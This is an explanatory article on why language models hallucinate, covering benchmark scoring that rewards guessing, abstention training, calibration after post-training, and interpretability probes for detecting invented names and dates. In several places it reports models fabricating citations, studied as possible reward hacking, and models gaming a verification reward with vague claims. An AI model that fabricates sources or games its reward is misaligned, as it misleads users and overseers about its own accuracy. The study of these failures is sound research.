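With a million invented places, the loss reached 39 points for realistic names but no more than 4 for random identifiers. A lack of storage space would have caused similar losses in both groups. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that similar names interfere with each other. In their mathematical model, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the activations for the two names. This is a form of entity confusion that begins during training.

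Another explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, because every example contains an answer. Kaplan and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with how few known facts the model lost when it was fine-tuned on random identifiers, which came with just as many unfamiliar facts. But they measured only the loss of known facts, so fine-tuning could still make a model more willing to invent answers about facts it never knew.

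The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, which cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, the same penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, mixing a few facts the model already knows into the later part of training.

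## Why do models guess instead of saying that they do not know?

Pretraining leaves gaps in what a model knows. The model could decline questions that fall into those gaps, but it often guesses instead. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to the tests that developers use to compare models, because most of them score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

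### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing. More generally, if at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, giving that answer has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

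A penalty for errors changes this. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let L be the number of points that a wrong answer costs. Answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), and abstaining still scores 0. Answering therefore pays only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0

p(1 + L) > L

p > L / (1 + L)

In the earlier example, a model gave 2021 a probability of 0.6 as the year of Anne Berg's prize. If that probability is well calibrated, the model should answer when L is 0 or 1 and abstain when it is 3 or 9. A model that is 80% sure should also answer when L is 3:

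| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of one third of a point for each wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at 25% confidence, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

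A test can also discourage guessing by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a 3-point penalty for errors. The appropriate threshold depends on how much harm an error could do. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could injure someone.

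### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives very little. On its ten-point scale, a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4.

Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score with a penalty of 1:

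| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The older o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had enough knowledge to match o4-mini, but abstaining had lowered its accuracy.

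These results show that the scoring favours guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models it has caused. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, but they did not measure the effect by training models under different scoring rules.

### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, they propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the question itself. A model can then guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

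To test the idea, they took a simple method for reducing hallucinations and asked whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt it. The model answers a question twice, independently. It then compares the two answers, and the software returns the first if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. The researchers applied this check to four leading models of late 2025 on all the SimpleQA questions. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check and then with it:

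| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

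The first column is accuracy, and the second is accuracy minus the error rate. The check lowered accuracy for every model. GPT-5's error rate fell from 44% to 14% and its accuracy fell by 7 points, but a ranking by accuracy reflects only the drop in accuracy.

The check raised every score when the question stated the rule. With a penalty of 1, it also raised them when the question didn't mention the penalty. At L = 0, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore come from having a second attempt, not from abstaining.

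Stating the penalty also helped without any check. Grok 4's score with L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not abstain nearly often enough when the penalty was higher. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

Kalai and colleagues ran the models with default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table does not compare companies fairly. They also concede that ordinary test questions are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Their scoring does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 2021". The check also can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

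A different experiment suggests that stated stakes work better than mere permission to abstain. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Answering pays if p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which puts the threshold at 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects:

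| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 35.5% | 81% |

For the last column, the researchers made each model guess whenever it abstained, to see whether it had withheld a right answer. The plain instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its right answers, and it made the older Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions. The payoffs had a more moderate effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered too often. If every answer had cleared the 70% threshold, fewer than 30% would have been wrong.

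### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

News reports about new models often quote a "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The current version has 3,000 questions. Its main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. A score of 0 means that a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones, so an error costs as much as a right answer earns, as with L = 1. The hallucination rate is a separate figure:

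hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines the other 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly. It is wrong on 20% of all questions, and on 25% of the 80 it answered.

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ enormously on this measure. The figures for the Gemini and Claude models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for OpenAI's from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

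| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |

"High" is the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so the difference in labels doesn't mean that Google's model had an easier test.

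A model with a higher rate can still make fewer errors. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-best accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its 59% applies to a relatively small number of missed questions. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and has a rate of 59% is wrong on 18% of all questions, while a model that is right on 60% and has a rate of 50% is wrong on 20%. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to offset a gap as wide as the one between 4% and 59%, because a model with a rate of 4% is wrong on at most 4% of all questions. But the rate doesn't measure how many of the questions a model declined it could have answered.

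Guessing can fall quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's guessing rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. The rise to 59% in November may not mean that guessing increased, since the September test may have used an earlier set of questions.

The firm's overall ranking also gives developers a reason to discourage guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. The model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions would score 8.5 points: 6 for accuracy and 2.5 for its 50% hallucination rate. If it guessed on the 20 questions it had declined and got half of them right, its accuracy would rise to 70%,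 but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, and it would score only 7 points. HLE-Diamond, another knowledge test in the same index, is still scored only on right answers.

### Invented citations

Test scores may push models to guess, and so may post-training, in which human judges or automatic graders may prefer an answer that looks well supported. A made-up reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal, such as the presence of references, while doing worse on the goal itself.

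Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct reference. Twelve open-weight models answered every question. They came from three families, each with a base model that had only been pretrained and three versions from later stages of training. A program with web search helped check whether the cited works existed.

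The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. These are the estimated shares of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

| | Question alone | With a request for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources. The post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of those answers, so length alone can't explain the effect.

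The fall among the base models is less informative because they seldom cited anything, whatever the prompt. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in only 5% of its answers. Naboulsi then added three more models, including a base version of Qwen2.5, whose fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations. The gap across all fifteen models was still 41.5 points.

Naboulsi's main prediction about training was that, if fabrication is a form of reward hacking, post-training should increase it most for real but obscure works, where a model is unlikely to remember the reference and the incentive to invent one is strongest. Fabrication on questions about those works rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the last stage of training, but, contrary to the prediction, it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting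 an effect of the expected size with twelve models, but the chance was 83% with fifteen, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

Ordinary instruction-following could explain the main result equally well. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks. If the user asks for two references and the model can't look any up, it may produce two plausible ones even if nothing in its training rewarded made-up references. The length experiment doesn't rule this out. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

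The number of citations also matters, because an answer fails if any one of its citations is fake. Adjusting for this number made the effect considerably smaller but didn't remove it.

The percentages are rough. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the automatic checking caught 78% of the fabrications, and 22% of the citations it called fabricated were not fabricated. Nobody else labelled the sample. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the study is not evidence about leading commercial systems.

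One of the other prompts told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of answers containing any citation fell from 68% to 32%, so even these models changed their behavior when the stated stakes changed.

### Training that rewards abstention

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) changed the reward. Their method, Binary RAR, trains a finished model further with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A second model compares each answer with web pages and gives it a reward of 1 if it contradicts none of them and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

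If this reward were used alone, the best strategy would be to abstain whenever the model is less than 100% certain, because an abstention always earns 1 and an answer earns 1 only if it is right. A second term in the training prevents this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The easiest way to satisfy both terms is to keep the answers that are likely to be right and replace the doubtful ones with abstentions. When the researchers made the second term too weak, the model earned rewards by giving short, uninformative replies.

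They tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and allowed it to abstain on both. The shares of right answers follow from the published figures:

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Declined | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

The paper's abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, errors fell by 62% on PopQA and 43% on GPQA. The model could still give the answers it had withheld. When the prompt required it to guess, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before the training.

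Training made long texts much shorter, which may disappoint readers who want a full account. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Scores for general chat, mathematics and programming mostly held up, though the researchers had planned to stop training if any of them fell by more than 10%. The reward penalizes only contradictions, so an invented detail that no web page mentions does not lower it.

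Chen and colleagues also trained the model with two other rewards. Rewarding it for VeriScore, the share of claims that a search supports, also reduced errors, but the model learned to write vague or irrelevant statements that were easy to confirm, and its chat score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. Rewarding it for a judge model's rating of overall quality raised the share of false claims in long texts from 61.9% to 65.4%. The increase is small, but it is direct evidence that rewarding answers for seeming good can make them less accurate.

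Checking every answer against the web is expensive. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced the checks with the model's own token probabilities. They had six small models answer a set of questions, then trained each to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where its answer had received the lowest probabilities. Nobody had to supply the right answers. For comparison, they also trained each model to abstain on the questions it had actually got wrong. The table gives the share of wrong answers among the questions each model still answered:

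| Model | Before training | Trained with correct answers | Trained on probabilities alone | Questions still answered, probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

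The two methods performed about equally well, though with 700 test questions the study couldn't have detected a small difference. Both made the model answer far fewer questions. Llama 3.1 8B originally got about 55 of every 100 questions right and 45 wrong, assuming that it answered them all. After the training it answered only 38, getting 32 right and 6 wrong. It gave up about 24 right answers to avoid 38 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points when a right answer earns one. On PopQA, Binary RAR gave up only about 2 right answers for every 44 errors avoided, but those questions were harder, so the model had fewer right answers to lose.

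Another weakness of training on probabilities is that it teaches a model to repeat wrong answers it already gives with high probability. Asaria and colleagues found that these confident errors made up most of the remaining wrong answers.

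## Does a model carry a signal that its statement may be false?

Token probabilities can't reveal the confident errors that remained after the training by Asaria and colleagues. But some of the other numbers a model computes internally help separate true statements from false ones.

### Three things called confidence

Suppose a chatbot without web search answers "Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019", which is wrong. Its confidence in this answer can mean three things:

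- **Tone:** the sentence contains no "perhaps" or "I think", so it sounds certain.
- **Token probability:** the model may have given "2019" a probability of only 0.3, and sampling happened to pick it.
- **Internal activations:** the numbers inside the model may show a pattern that is common when a name is unfamiliar or a statement is false. Researchers can train a classifier to look for such patterns.

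The probability a model states can differ from its token probabilities. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that are told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models repeat the 70% when asked, but their token probabilities when they simulate tosses don't match it.

A model's stated confidence is often too high. Hu and colleagues note that in the original SimpleQA study, every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

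### Asking the same question several times

Token probabilities also depend on wording. "2021", "In 2021" and "She won it in 2021" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling several answers to one question and having another model group them by meaning.

Suppose that of ten answers about Anne Berg's prize, six give 2021, three give 2019 and one gives 2020. The share of the largest group, 60%, is one measure of the model's confidence. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest form it is:

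SE = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c), summed over every group c

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. The result in this example is 1.30 bits. It would be 3.32 bits if all ten answers had different meanings and 0 if all ten had the same one. A high value means the model may be guessing. A value of 0 means the model's answers are consistent, but they may all be wrong.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the share of the largest group was well calibrated for base models, which have had only pretraining.

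The explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues resembles the argument by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining tends to correct probabilities that are too high or too low. But to correct its confidence in a whole answer, the model must predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. It often can't when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and base models that reasoned step by step were not reliably calibrated. Post-trained models weren't either, whether or not they reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only part of their explanation, but their experiments fit it.

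### What post-training does to the probabilities

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much post-training distorts the probabilities. They gave 22,267 short factual questions to five open-weight models before and after post-training. They counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Model | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
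|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30.

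The paper emphasises that near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. But near-certain answers that were right also became much more common, so a fairer comparison is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, shown in the third column and calculated from the published counts. That share was at most 4% before post-training, roughly what such high probabilities imply, and 11% to 26% afterwards.

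Without the chat format, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions. But removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters and only a small part to the chat format, which these results don't fully support. The paper also gives two different counts for the same post-trained Qwen model, 1,768 and 924. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

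The effect also depends on the kind of post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares different methods of further training one small Qwen model on the same data. The model's calibration error was 0.034 after training on example answers and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that the result also depends on where in the text one measures confidence. After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence at the start of its reasoning poorly predicted whether it would answer correctly, but its confidence in correct and incorrect attempts quickly diverged once it had settled on an approach.

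The conversation may also affect a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies the same answer.

One common form of post-training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Huang and colleagues limited how far this gap could grow, which cut Mistral's near-certain errors by up to 35%, or 850 errors. These figures imply that more than 1,500 remained, compared with 97 in the base model.

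### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs inside a model that it recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded the rest.

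They then used sparse autoencoders, the tool behind HalluSAE, to split the activations at the end of each name into features. For each feature they calculated:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A score near 1 marks a feature for known entities, and a score near −1 marks one for unknown entities. The best features worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers of the model. One known-entity feature was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. An unknown-entity feature was active for an invented player called Wilson Brown and for "20 Angry Men". The extra letter in "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the unknown-entity feature.

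To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller model by changing its activations:

x_new = x + α × d

Here x is the original activations, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing this direction from the model made it refuse much less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without this change.

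The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by interfering with recall. Normally, attention in the later layers copies facts from the name to the position where the model writes its answer. Steering towards "unknown" weakened this attention, even for famous names. The features came from the base model but still controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training used a distinction that pretraining had already created.

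The steering changed the activations by about twice their usual size, and its effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are also noisy, since a model can guess facts about an entity it has never encountered.

These features reflect whether a name is familiar, not whether a statement about it is true. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that comes closer to detecting false statements. Its activity just before the answer separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

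### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used the copy to trace how features activate or suppress each other, then tested the results by changing features in the original model.

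They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The difference seems to arise in three steps:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the refusal.
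3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal.

When the researchers activated Haiku's "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh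 Batson, a co-author of the study. A model trained on many texts about Anne Berg, but none that gave the year of her prize, could similarly give a wrong year.

These are selected examples from one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The changes also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features, for instance, wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. So the traced circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

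### Flagging invented names as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find invented names, dates and references in long answers. They asked Llama and other models for detailed answers on many subjects, including famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date or similar detail as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted every detail that was unsupported or impossible to settle as a hallucination.

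Their simplest detector, a linear probe, turns the activations at each token into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activations in one of the last layers, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. Training therefore shifted gradually from evaluating every token in a phrase to evaluating the phrase by its highest-scoring token. A stronger detector, the LoRA probe, also makes small adjustments to the model itself.

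The table gives each method's AUC, another name for AUROC. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct items flagged, for every score at which the detector could raise a warning. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | AUC, long answers | Errors caught with 10% false alarms, long answers | AUC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
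| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The comparison on long answers is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because it was designed for short answers and had to be adapted. On short trivia answers the gap was narrower, and with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92).

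The probes also worked on text by other models. A LoRA probe built on one model typically had an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on its own model's answers. This suggests that a probe mostly detects signs of error in how the reading model processes a statement, rather than uncertainty in the model that wrote it.

The labels limit what the probes can learn. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test, Claude found 81% of planted errors but also flagged 16% of unchanged details. Because details that Claude couldn't confirm counted as hallucinations, the probes may have partly learned to flag obscure facts.

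The probes also aren't reliable enough to decide when a model should abstain. Obeso and colleagues estimate that a meaningful reduction in hallucinations would also remove about half of the correct answers. Because the probes are designed to detect invented details, they can miss an error such as "Anna Berg, a physicist in Bergen", in which every part is real but the combination is false.

### Errors that disappear when the question changes

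A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the right one. Kim and colleagues ask the same question in different words, with different instructions and sampling settings, and sort wrong answers by what happens:

- **Semantic illusion:** the original answer is wrong, but at least one variation produces the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** every answer is wrong, and none expresses doubt.
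- **Expressed uncertainty:** no answer is right, but at least one admits doubt, for example by saying "I don't know".

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations in this scheme. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues used up to 30 paraphrases of each question, but labels based on about ten agreed well with those from the full set (kappa of about 0.8). Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

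Some semantic illusions may be lucky guesses. For the typical question in this group, Llama answered only 13% of the paraphrases correctly and Gemma 17%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each try has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent tries. One right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact.

The researchers re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how often the seven detectors based on uncertainty missed each kind of error, with and without an additional instruction that let the model say "I don't know":

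| Kind of wrong answer | Share without the option | Share with it | Missed without the option | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

Offering the option moved most confabulations into the group with expressed uncertainty. The model made the remaining confabulations under every condition without expressing uncertainty, and the detectors missed half of them. Without the option, the detectors missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often.

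The 50.4% is an average across detectors whose results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. The remaining confabulations are also rare. If the averages hold, the detectors would miss about 35 of every 100 wrong answers, including 23 semantic illusions and 2 confabulations. Firm, stable errors are the hardest to detect, but they are a small part of what these detectors miss.

Confabulations are also hard to correct. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that read internal activations were best at finding confabulations, and those that relied on the wording were worst.

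Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% as inconsistent output. Of 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. If a test doesn't make this distinction, a detector can score well by finding answers that the model would have labeled uncertain if given the option.

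### Why firm errors are hard to detect

Suppose a model wrongly answers "2019" every time someone asks for the year of Anne Berg's prize, and assigns that answer a probability of 0.97. Its token entropy is low and its semantic entropy is zero, as they would be if the answer were right. A detector based on these measures can't flag the error without also flagging correct answers with the same entropy values.

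Such errors seem to be common among the near-certain mistakes of post-trained models. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to the questions behind these mistakes, the models kept giving the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. They also report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones. But Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on short trivia questions, so the drop can't apply to every test. Huang and colleagues' focus on near-certain answers, which vary little from sample to sample, could explain part of the difference.

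A model can be confidently wrong even when it is able to give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They put each question into a longer prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

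The threshold for "high certainty" was a probability of only 0.5 for one base Mistral model, but in the post-trained version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The same confident errors also recurred across two prompts far more often than chance would predict.

One of the two prompts may exaggerate the problem. It has the model answer as Bob, a student who only needs to pass a test and should guess rather than leave a question blank. A wrong answer could therefore be a reasonable imitation of a mediocre student. The other prompt, the child's request, doesn't have this flaw, and it also produced confident errors.

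*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), found that methods for reducing hallucinations could work well on average but fail disproportionately on these confident errors. Probes trained specifically to find such errors outperformed general methods by only 1% to 5%. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce near-certain errors with five methods that require no retraining, including warnings in the prompt and asking the model to correct itself. When a method had to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, it eliminated at most about 8% of the near-certain errors.
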